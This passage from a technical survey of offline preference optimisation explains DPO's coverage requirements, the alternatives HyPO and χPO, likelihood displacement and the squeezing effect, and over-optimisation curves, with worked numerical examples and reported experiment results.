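These examples are arguably unfair to DPO because they let the learned reward be arbitrarily wrong about C. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) analyzes DPO under much more favorable assumptions. It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with a bounded true reward $r^*$, and that the reference model generated the responses in the dataset. It also assumes that DPO learns the reward well, meaning that the average squared error of the implicit reward, over responses drawn from the reference model, is at most some small number $\varepsilon$.

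What matters then is how far a policy can move away from the responses on which the reward is accurate. Global coverage holds with constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ if, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}.$$

"Every policy" includes one that always writes the response with the lowest probability under the reference model, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is one divided by that probability. It is 10 in the illustration, and at least about $10^{102}$ for a language model that can write all the twenty-token sequences counted earlier.

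Partial coverage limits the same ratio, but only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}$. Its constant, $C_{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}}$, is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ and can be much smaller.

Song and colleagues measure a policy's value $J$ as its average true reward minus the KL penalty. If the reward model's average squared error is also at most $\varepsilon$, and its scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, their bounds are

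$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) \le O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) \le O\big(C_{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad \varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}} = \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

Both proofs first show that the trained policy's shortfall is at most the average error in the learned reward differences, over pairs with one response from the best policy and one from the trained policy. But the errors are only assumed to be small on average over the reference model's responses. If the trained policy produces some response 100 times as often as the reference model does, an error on that response counts 100 times as much. The bound therefore grows with the largest possible ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's.

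For RLHF, only the ratios for policies near the reference model matter. RLHF could choose the reference model, whose KL penalty is zero, so the policy it does choose must do at least as well on the objective. That policy's average score can be at most $2R'$ higher than the reference model's, so its penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ can't exceed $2R'$.

DPO has no such limit. Song and colleagues prove this with an example of three responses, of which the reference model generates only the first two. They construct a policy whose implicit reward is too low by exactly $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ on both, which satisfies the accuracy assumption. This policy multiplies the best policy's probabilities for the first two responses by $\exp(-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta)$ and gives the remaining probability to the third. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon} = 0.01$, the third response gets about 9.5%. Since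 the reference model never generates it, the KL divergence is infinite and $J$ is minus infinity. A similar construction works for IPO.

So global coverage is sufficient and, in this sense, necessary for DPO. The necessity result shows only that a disastrous policy is consistent with accurate learning, not that training would produce one. The policy is also disastrous only because of the KL term, since people might like the third response.

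The most important assumption is that the reward model's scores have a limit. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail on the same example if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. They argue that this assumption is realistic for RLHF because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, while DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit.

The "online" method in the theorem is ordinary RLHF, with a reward model that is trained on the same offline pairs as DPO and then frozen. No one gives new feedback, so the result is not a case for collecting it.

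Raheja and Pochhi misstate the theorem differently. They define partial coverage as coverage of the optimal policy alone and say online methods need only this. Song and colleagues require coverage of every policy within the KL budget, and conjecture that covering only the optimal policy would not be enough for RLHF with a KL penalty. Raheja and Pochhi also attribute the result to online methods' ability to explore, which the proof does not use.

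### Adding the penalty back to DPO

If DPO's problem is that it never computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, developers could add that penalty, as Song and colleagues do in hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of recorded pairs. It also samples responses from the current policy, estimates the KL divergence on those samples, and adds the estimate to the loss with a weight $\lambda$. The sampled responses need no labels and no reward model.

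In the illustration, this would decide between P and Q. Among all policies that make A nine times as likely as B, the divergence is smallest when C has a probability of about 13%, close to the reference model's 10%.

Song and colleagues tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human preferences between summaries, using Pythia models of two sizes and GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
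|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

When they trained for five passes over the data instead of one, HyPO also stayed closer to the reference model on validation prompts.

The results for general chat were more mixed. When only the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct were trained, DPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

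HyPO still has a lower win rate than PPO on summaries. Song and colleagues say this may mean their theory does not explain all the benefits of online RLHF, and suggest that an explicit reward model may generalise better. Experiments by Tang and colleagues also indicate that coverage alone does not explain the gap between online and offline training.

### Why the usual KL penalty is too weak

A policy can have a small KL divergence from the reference model and still write some responses far more often than the reference model does. For example, a policy R could copy the reference model 95% of the time and otherwise write one particular response, which the reference model writes once in a million times. R's divergence is only 0.49 nats, compared with Q's 1.79. But R writes the rare response 50,000 times as often as the reference model, while Q's largest ratio is 9.

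With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty on R is about 0.05 points of reward. If the reward model overrates the rare response by two points, writing it 5% of the time adds 0.1 to the average score, which is more than the penalty. The reward model could easily make such an error, because a dataset with two responses per prompt will almost never contain the rare response.

Song and colleagues note that a divergence of $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}$ allows a ratio of roughly $\exp(\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}/\pi(y \mid x))$ for a response $y$, so the $C_{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}}$ in their condition is always finite but can be extremely large. If the reward limit is $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, their theorem allows a KL budget of 20 nats, and a policy that nearly always writes one response could then favour it by a factor of about 485 million. RLHF's advantage in the theorem may therefore be small in practice.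 *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) treats RLHF with a frozen reward model and DPO as offline methods with the same weakness.

Huang and colleagues ask whether over-optimisation is unavoidable when data are limited, or whether current algorithms use the data poorly. They favour the second answer because offline reinforcement learning has a well-studied remedy, called pessimism. A pessimistic algorithm chooses the response with the highest reward under the least favourable estimates consistent with the data. Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 1.0, give or take 0.1, because raters have compared it many times. Response C has an estimated reward of 1.3, give or take 1.0, because they have hardly compared it at all. An algorithm that uses only the estimated rewards picks C. A pessimistic one compares the lower bounds, 0.9 and 0.3, and picks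 A. This counteracts the tendency, described earlier, for the top-scoring option to be one whose reward has been overestimated.

The difficulty for language models is measuring the uncertainty, since nobody can keep an error bar for every possible response. Huang and colleagues use a coefficient that does this indirectly:

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

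averaged over prompts. Apart from a constant shift and scale, this is the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the reference model. It measures how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|r_\phi - r^*|\big] \le \sqrt{C^{\pi} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(r_\phi - r^*)^2\big]}.$$

For P, Q and R, the coefficients are about 1.5, 8.1 and 2,500. If the reward model's typical error on the reference model's responses is 0.1 points, its average error could be as high as 0.12 points on P's responses, 0.28 on Q's and 5 on R's. Penalising this coefficient is therefore similar to subtracting an error bar from each policy's score. By this measure R is the riskiest of the three, even though its KL divergence is smaller than Q's.

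Researchers in offline reinforcement learning call coefficients like these concentrability coefficients. If an algorithm has a guarantee under single-policy concentrability, the amount of data it needs to match a good policy depends only on how well the dataset covers that policy. Under all-policy concentrability, the amount depends on the worst-covered policy the algorithm might have chosen. This second condition is much more demanding because the candidates will include policies like R.

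### Chi-squared preference optimisation

To get the stronger guarantee without a reward model, Huang and colleagues change the function that connects probabilities to implicit rewards. Write $z$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. DPO's implicit reward is $\beta \log z$. In chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), it is

$$\beta\,\phi(z), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z,$$

and the algorithm also clips the difference between two implicit rewards to a fixed range. The rest of the loss is the same as in DPO.

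The new term comes from solving the reward maximisation problem with a chi-squared penalty added to the KL penalty. The logarithm is still needed because, with a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the substitution that DPO relies on then fails.

In the illustration, multiplying P's probabilities for A and B by one eighth gives Q's. This leaves the difference between the two logarithms unchanged, so DPO can't separate the policies, but it shrinks the difference between the two ratios. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no clipping, the χPO loss is about 0.55 for P and 0.59 for Q, so χPO favours P without sampling anything. The χPO loss still has no term for C, and it could be equal for other pairs of policies.

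More generally, the combined penalty limits how far the best policy can move from the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the best policy can make a response at most about $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$ times as likely as it is under the reference model. Under the KL penalty alone, this factor can be as high as about $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the two limits are roughly 11 and 22,000.

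The main theorem says that, with high probability, the policy $\hat\pi$ that χPO learns from $n$ pairs satisfies

$$J_r(\pi) - J_r(\hat\pi) \lesssim V_{\max}\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for any comparison policy $\pi$, provided that $\beta$ suits that policy. Here $J_r$ is the average true reward with no penalty, $V_{\max}$ limits the differences between implicit rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. If developers can't tune $\beta$ to the policy, a similar bound holds with $C^{\pi}$ in place of its square root. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, responses sampled from the reference model, and a model class that contains the best policy under the combined penalty.

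χPO can compete with any policy that the data cover well, however badly they cover the others. It can't find excellent responses that the reference model almost never writes, because $C^{\pi}$ is huge for any policy that writes them. Huang and colleagues also construct a problem in which DPO's shortfall shrinks only as $1/\log n$ whatever the value of $\beta$, while χPO's shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Going from a thousand pairs to a million would halve DPO's shortfall and divide χPO's by about 32. They also show that adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO, which others had proposed as a remedy, fails in the same problem.

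In preliminary tests on TL;DR, Huang and colleagues measured these win rates:

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The top row is the standard setting for DPO, and the two methods differ there by less than the standard errors, so χPO didn't clearly produce a better model than well-tuned DPO. It degraded the model far less than DPO did when the penalty was weak or training went on too long, although its win rate still fell by more than eight points after four passes at $\beta = 0.05$.

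### How sampling from the policy improves coverage

So far the dataset has stayed fixed. When developers collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses, coverage can improve during training. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple version of this process in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, a judge labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch using the original reference model.

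The analysis uses policies that depend on a fixed list of features of each response, with one adjustable weight per feature. If the current weights are within a distance $r$ of the ideal ones, the coverage coefficient for the next batch is at most $e^{2r}$. This bound is about 22,000 at a distance of 5, 55 at a distance of 2, and 7 at a distance of 1. A policy that moves closer to the target therefore produces more informative responses, so another batch of the same size brings it even closer.

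To reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in the weights, a learner restricted to samples from the starting policy needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case, where $C$ is the starting coverage coefficient. On-policy DPO needs about

$$\max\!\left(\frac{\rho^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \log\frac{\rho}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the maximum starting distance. With $C = 20{,}000$, $\rho = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and ignoring constants and further logarithms, that is 200 million comparisons offline and one million on-policy.

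On-policy sampling still needs about $C$ comparisons in the first batch, because the starting policy has to write some useful responses before anyone can prefer them. If the reference model almost never writes a good answer to a prompt, sampling from it again won't help. Kim and colleagues suggest using large batches early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when the aim is precision.

Offline data can also do much better than this comparison implies. Kim and colleagues design a fixed distribution of responses, computed before training, that spreads comparisons evenly across the features. If half of each batch comes from this distribution and half from the current policy, two rounds are enough and the starting coverage no longer matters. The lower bound for offline learning applies to data sampled from the starting policy, so the poor offline result is partly due to which responses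 were chosen, not just how early they were collected. However, the design requires known features and a calculation over every prompt, which would be hard to do for a real language model.

### When is trusting the estimates enough?

Theorists usually add exploration to online algorithms, by favouring responses with uncertain rewards, and add pessimism to offline ones. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that neither is always necessary. Greedy sampling here means fitting the preferences and then using the best policy for the fitted estimate, without adjusting for uncertainty. It is different from greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. In the paper's online algorithm, the current policy generates one response in each pair and the reference model generates the other.

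They prove that the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only as $\log T$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ in an earlier result for general preferences. In the offline setting, they report that about $1/\varepsilon$ samples are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value, and that the data need to cover only a single policy.

Wu and colleagues' result seems to contradict Song and colleagues' conjecture and Huang and colleagues' case for pessimism, but the papers define success differently. Wu and colleagues include the KL penalty in the target and hold $\beta$ fixed. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any reward function gives every response a probability within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference model's. Samples from the reference model therefore cover every policy the algorithm could choose, to within that factor. Huang and colleagues count only the true reward,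 so $\beta$ has to shrink as the data grow, or the penalty will limit how much reward the policy can earn.

The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ multiplies Wu and colleagues' online bound. It is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about $3 \times 10^{43}$ at $\beta = 0.01$, and Kim and colleagues describe values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1 as typical. Trusting the estimates is therefore enough when the penalty is strong compared with the range of rewards, but when $\beta$ is near 0.01, the bound is too loose to guarantee much.

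### Assumptions that real language models break

Most of these results assume that the responses in the dataset came from the reference model. Developers often run DPO on responses from other sources, and the relevant ratio is then between the policy's probabilities and those of the source. The data can therefore cover the policy's responses poorly even before training starts.

The strict impossibility results also require a response that the reference model never writes, but ordinary language models give every sequence some probability. For these models, the bound is finite but has a very large constant. A bound with a factor of $10^{102}$ guarantees nothing useful, but it doesn't imply that DPO will do badly, and in practice DPO often improves a model.

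Assuming Bradley–Terry preferences is another simplification, because the preferences of a group of raters can form cycles. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve their single-policy guarantee for general preferences. Kim and colleagues assume that the judge reports preferences according to the true probabilities. If the judge is biased, the model converges just as fast to the judge's preferences.

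The three-response examples differ from a language model most in how they generalise. They treat each response as separate, so comparing A with B gives no information about C. In a language model, all responses share the same parameters. Song and colleagues analyse the case where rewards and policies depend linearly on known features. They prove that DPO can then raise the probability of the best response even if it never appears in the data, while lowering the probability of every response that does.

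Suppose replies can be polite or rude and short or long, and the reference model writes each of the four kinds 25% of the time. Raters prefer both long polite replies and short rude replies to long rude ones. No comparison includes a short polite reply. If training multiplies the odds of politeness and of brevity by $e$ each, short polite replies rise to 53%, while both kinds of chosen reply fall to 20%. This fall in the probability of chosen replies is called likelihood displacement, and it happens here even though the policy has improved.

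For this to work, the data need to cover the features that matter, which is far easier than covering every response. But the same mechanism can also do harm. For example, training on the earlier medical answers can make answers with citations more likely, instead of accurate ones. When probability moves away from the recorded pairs, whether it goes to good or bad answers depends on which responses are similar in the network's representations. The coverage theorems take those similarities as given.

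## What happens to the model as offline training goes on?

As DPO training goes on, the preferred responses often become less likely, even while the loss improves. Suppose the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, and training changes the log-probabilities of one pair as follows, with $\beta = 0.1$:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen response | −40 | −45 |
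| Log-probability of the rejected response | −42 | −60 |
| Difference in implicit reward | 0 | 1.3 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.241 |

The loss has fallen by about 65%, even though the chosen response is now about 148 times less likely. It fell because the rejected response is about 66 million times less likely, and the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. The loss would be exactly the same if the chosen response's log-probability had risen to −27 and the rejected one's had stayed at −42.

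*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) calls this likelihood displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The displacement is now better explained by how a language model turns scores into probabilities and by how similar the two responses are. Earlier papers had attributed it to limited model capacity, interactions between training examples, or the initial SFT phase.

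### Pushing down a response that was already unlikely

At each position in a response, a language model computes a score, or logit, $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. In a simple model where training can change each logit freely, a gradient step of size $\eta$ against token $y$ has this effect:

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta\,\big(p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y]\big).$$

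The logit of $y$ falls. Every other logit rises in proportion to that token's current probability, so the likeliest token gets the biggest boost. Here is what one step of size 5 does to four options:

| Option | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

D had only one percentage point of probability to lose, but A gained 29, nearly all from B and C, which the update did not target. Pushing down A instead moves most of its probability to B and leaves C almost unchanged.

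Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the target always loses probability and that the likeliest of the other options always gains. What happens to the rest depends on the distribution. For a very small step, it follows from the update rule that an option $i$ other than the target gains only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y.$$

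When D is the target, the right-hand side is about 0.45, and only A's probability exceeds it. If all the options were equally likely, the right-hand side would be zero and every option except D would gain probability. The threshold is higher when the distribution is more peaked or the target is less likely. Language models usually give most of the probability to a few tokens, so lowering the probability of a response that the policy would hardly ever write also lowers the probability of almost every other token except the most likely ones.

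Ren and Sutherland argue that this is common in off-policy DPO, because responses written by another model or a person are often unlikely under the policy. For models that process images as well as text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) similarly attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks well below the chosen ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but the push against the rejected response can still be disproportionately large.

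To look for the effect in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They used 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dialogue dataset, and 5,000 from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability the model assigned to various responses, including the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, answers to unrelated questions, and scrambled words.

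During DPO, the probabilities of all these responses fell, although that of the chosen response sometimes rose at first. Paraphrases of the chosen response lost probability more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected one, so the policy was learning the preference. To find where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland added up the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position in each chosen response. Over eight passes through the data, this sum rose from −113 to −63. For a 100-token response, the typical top token's probability would rise from about 32% to about 53%.

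This is good evidence that the policy's predictions became more peaked, but weaker evidence about which complete answers became more likely, because the top tokens at successive positions don't necessarily form a sentence the model would write. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the peaks could explain why some models start repeating phrases. They also found that the probabilities fell faster when the model had more SFT before DPO, which the theory predicts because longer SFT makes the policy's predictions more peaked.

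Their proof covers only the push against the rejected response, but DPO also pulls up the chosen one. If the two responses differ in a single token after the same text, and each logit can move freely, the combined update raises the chosen token's logit, lowers the rejected token's, and leaves the others alone, so the chosen token must gain probability. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation but say that squeezing dominates when the preceding texts are dissimilar. This happens in long responses, where the texts diverge after the first few words and nothing offsets the push against the rejected response's later tokens.

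### When the two responses are too alike

Razin and colleagues tested the case where squeezing should cancel. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-token responses. After one pass of SFT, they ran DPO on a single prompt and repeated this with ten different prompts for each setting. These are the average probabilities of the preferred token before DPO and at its lowest point:

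| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
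| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The size of the fall does not reliably indicate how harmful it is. Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering "Yes", but the tokens that became notably more likely were other spellings of the same answer. Harm occurred when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings. Razin and colleagues found similar results in models without the SFT phase.

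To explain this, they drop the assumption that logits can move freely. A language model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, and each token in its vocabulary has a vector. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector and the hidden embedding. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden embedding in the direction of No's vector minus Never's, which raises the logit of any other token whose vector points that way.

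Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, and the first measures how affirmative a token is. Never might then be a more extreme version of No:

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 24% |
| Never | (−3, 0) | −3 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +3 | 5% | 76% |

No's vector minus Never's is (1, 1), and the changes are the inner products of this direction with each token's vector. The model now favours No over Never by 63 to 1, up from 8.5 to 1, so the DPO loss has improved. But moving away from Never also meant moving towards Yes. (The numbers are invented, and real training also changes the token vectors.)

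For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen response and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one, Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. Researchers tested this by ranking the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and training separate models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen responses' log-probabilities fell more in sets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

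The score also depends on the lengths of the responses. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, a pair with 10 tokens in the chosen response and 20 in the rejected one would score $200 - 100 = 100$, and a pair with those lengths swapped would score $200 - 400 = -200$. Razin and colleagues therefore use a length-normalised version when selecting data.

### How safety training made models less safe

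Displacement did serious damage in Razin and colleagues' safety experiment. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in its training set, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model ranked the responses when both had the same label.

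After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. Refusal was the only training goal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. On these prompts, DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never", and some of the probability shifted to responses that complied. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, also lowered the refusal rates.

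These responses came from the model itself before training, so off-policy data can't be the cause. Razin and colleagues also tried responses that various other models wrote and people labelled. With this data, unlike with the model's own responses, the chosen responses became more likely and the refusal rates didn't drop.

That seems to conflict with Ren and Sutherland's account, in which responses not sampled from the policy cause more squeezing, but the two accounts concern different properties of a preference pair. Sampling from the policy makes the rejected response more likely under the policy, which should reduce squeezing. It may also make the two responses more alike, which should increase the kind of displacement that Razin and colleagues found. Fresh responses could therefore help or hurt, depending on which effect is larger.

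The "squeezing effect" is only one of the mechanisms that can cause "likelihood displacement", but *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms.

### Why the KL penalty doesn't prevent this

The parameter $\beta$ is supposed to keep the policy close to the reference model. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar and colleagues argue that it fails when preferences are certain or nearly certain.

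Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that wins 80% of the time has a reward lead of $\log 4$, or about 1.4, and a response that always wins has an infinite lead. DPO fits these leads by widening the gap between the two responses' log-ratios, with a target gap equal to the reward lead divided by $\beta$. An infinite lead therefore makes the target gap infinite for any positive $\beta$.

Preference datasets make this worse, because they often contain only one judgement per pair. Even if 60% of people would prefer the first response, a single judgement gives the chosen response a win rate of 100%. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) describes deterministic preferences as the usual case.

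Their alternative is IPO, which maximises the probability that the policy's response beats a comparison response, minus a KL penalty. A probability can't exceed one, so the benefit of moving away from the reference model is limited. Write $h$ for the gap between the two log-ratios. The loss on a pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

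(Some papers use a target of $1/\beta$, so the same $\beta$ can mean different things.) If the policy could set each gap freely, training to the minimum with $\beta = 0.1$ would produce these gaps:

| Share of judgements for the first response | Gap under DPO | Gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5.0 |

A real training run stops long before the gap becomes infinite, and DPO's updates shrink as the gap grows. But the length of training then determines how far the policy moves, although $\beta$ was meant to control this. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues in which DPO overfits and IPO does not.

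IPO limits the gap, but it does not keep the chosen response likely. In the example at the start of this section, the gap grows from 0 to 13, which raises the IPO loss from 25 to 64, so IPO training would counteract the change. If the rejected response had fallen only to −52, the gap would be exactly 5 and the IPO loss would be zero, but the chosen response would still be 148 times less likely than before. Razin and colleagues also found displacement with IPO in their one-token experiments. IPO also does not reliably preserve other abilities. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, training on dialogue preferences with either DPO or IPO significantly lowered scores on three unrelated benchmarks, two of them in mathematics.

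### Quality rises and then falls

Displacement is a change in probabilities, and a policy can improve while it happens. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) measured response quality throughout training to see when policies get worse. "Direct alignment algorithms" is the paper's term for DPO and similar methods.

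They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops widening the gap between two responses once it reaches a set size. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method, to allow different amounts of KL divergence from the reference model. GPT-4 then judged the policies' summaries against the ones in the dataset.

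With all three methods, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from the reference model, then fell as it moved further. When $\beta$ was low, most of the 6.9B runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass over the data. After that, the win rate fell while the KL divergence kept growing, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

Smaller models did worse. The 1B model moved much further from the reference model at the same settings and began to over-optimise almost immediately. Models trained with IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model than those trained with DPO or SLiC, and the 6.9B IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues found similar trends with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and with Anthropic's dialogue data, but lacked the computing power to test larger models.

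They fitted the win rates with a curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used for RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and the curve peaks at $d = \exp(a/b - 1)$. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. The results therefore support a rise followed by a fall, but they don't show that this formula is right.

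RLHF and DPO can produce similar curves for different reasons. DPO has no reward model to exploit, so Rafailov and colleagues attribute its curve to the weakness covered in the last section, that very different policies can minimise its loss. They reproduced this in a small artificial problem with one preference pair and a simple recurrent network. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair and made both sequences in the pair less likely.

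They also tested whether likelihood displacement means that quality is falling. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before running DPO, so those responses resemble samples from the reference model. For such samples, the average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

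which can't be positive. Any policy that differs from the reference model must therefore make such responses less likely on average. In their experiments, win rates first rose and then fell as the chosen responses lost probability. Some displacement is a normal part of improvement in this setup, so a training method that prevented all of it might also prevent some of the improvement.

Length accounts for part of what these policies learn. Rafailov and colleagues found that a response's length predicted its implicit reward best in the smallest model and when $\beta$ kept the policy close to the reference model. They interpret this to mean that a policy relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or is kept close to the reference model. Adding a length correction to the loss did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

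### What could developers change?

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses three choices that affect the quality of the final policy: the loss function, the policy used to normalise the log-probabilities, and the source of the responses. Most proposed remedies change the loss, and each addresses a different part of the problem.

The most direct remedy is to add a term that keeps the chosen response likely, as Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024. A simple version adds a supervised loss, $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$. In the opening example, the DPO loss falls by 0.45 as the chosen response's log-probability drops from −40 to −45. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the supervised loss rises by 0.5, so the total loss increases. Razin and colleagues found that a supervised term prevented the fall in refusal rates. However, the term doesn't distinguish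 between responses outside the data, and it still fails on Huang and colleagues' theoretical counterexample.

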